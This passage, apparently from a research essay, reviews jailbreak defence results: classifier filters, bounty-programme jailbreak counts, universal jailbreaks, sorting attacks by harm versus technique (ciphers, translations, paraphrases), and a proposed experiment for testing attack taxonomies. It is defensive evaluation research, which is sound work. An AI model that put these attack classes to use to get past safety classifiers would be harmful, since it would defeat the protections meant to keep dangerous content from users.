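The remedy for both classes was to have one classifier read the answer together with the request. Paid testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the earlier design and two in 226,000 against the new one. The rate fell by about half, but this is weak evidence of improvement. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four jailbreaks on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. Universal jailbreaks also seem harder to find in the new design, since the only one took 100 hours, while the four against the old design took an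 average of 27.

Anthropic then reduced the computation the system needed by running a simpler check on all traffic and a more demanding one only on suspicious exchanges. Testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak of the first version, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version also uses the model's internal activity. In about 1,700 hours of testing, it had one serious jailbreak and no universal one, and it refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. The experts' success against the earlier version is a reason not to treat this test result as a guarantee.

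### Is harm the better way to sort?

These results favour sorting attacks by harm when deciding what to block. One description of prohibited content protected against many attack methods, including some that the developers had left out of training, while a list of disguises has not yet worked as well.

But Anthropic also took methods into account, training the classifiers on translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques. Adding more kinds of variation generally improved the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues described the defence's failures by method, because the prohibited content was the same as before. Their two classes roughly met the test of a shared remedy, since both depended on the defence not seeing the request and the answer together.

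A list of harms can also be incomplete. Three of the six threats in the Sangfor study were new subjects in ordinary wording, and the original filter did worst on one of them. Ming and colleagues also tried the method from *AdaptiveGuard*, which updates a filter when an input looks unusual. It never updated the filter for either kind of misinformation because the wording was ordinary. Anthropic's successful protection covers a few subjects where dangerous answers contain recognisable technical information. It would not easily extend to an agent that sends an ordinary-looking file to the wrong person.

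The classifiers' success also provides little information about how to repair the model itself, because a filter on answers can stop attacks that work for different reasons.

### A test with the classes fixed in advance

Sangfor's data come close to a proper test, because the threats appeared in live traffic after the company released its filter. But staff described each new threat only after seeing examples of it, so they could define the class to fit attacks that already looked alike. To test whether an existing taxonomy divides attacks usefully, researchers would have to settle its classes and labelling rules before seeing the new attacks.

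They could then train several copies of one filter, each on a few attacks from a single class, together with harmless requests in the same disguise. Over the next six months, they would collect newly invented attacks. People who did not know how the filters had performed would assign these attacks to classes. With every filter set to the same false-alarm rate, the researchers would calculate

*class benefit = fall in success of new attacks inside the class − fall in success of new attacks outside it*

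Suppose new attacks of every kind succeed 40 per cent of the time against a copy of the model without defence training, and training on ciphers reduces this to 10 per cent for new ciphers and 35 per cent for everything else. The success rate falls by 30 percentage points for new ciphers and 5 for other attacks, so the benefit is 25 points. If the classes were arbitrary, the average benefit should be about zero.

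Researchers could sort the same new attacks by technique, construction and harm, and compare the average benefit under each scheme. They would also have to report how many attacks fitted no class, because a scheme could otherwise score well by covering only the easy cases. For failure modes and dispositions, they would need to retrain copies of the model, since a filter does not change the model's training or tendencies.

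Finally, they could pay skilled attackers to spend the same number of hours on each filter and record which classes of attack succeeded. If attackers facing the cipher filter had to switch to another class of attack, the filter would be effective against ciphers in general. It would have learned only the examples if they got through with another cipher.
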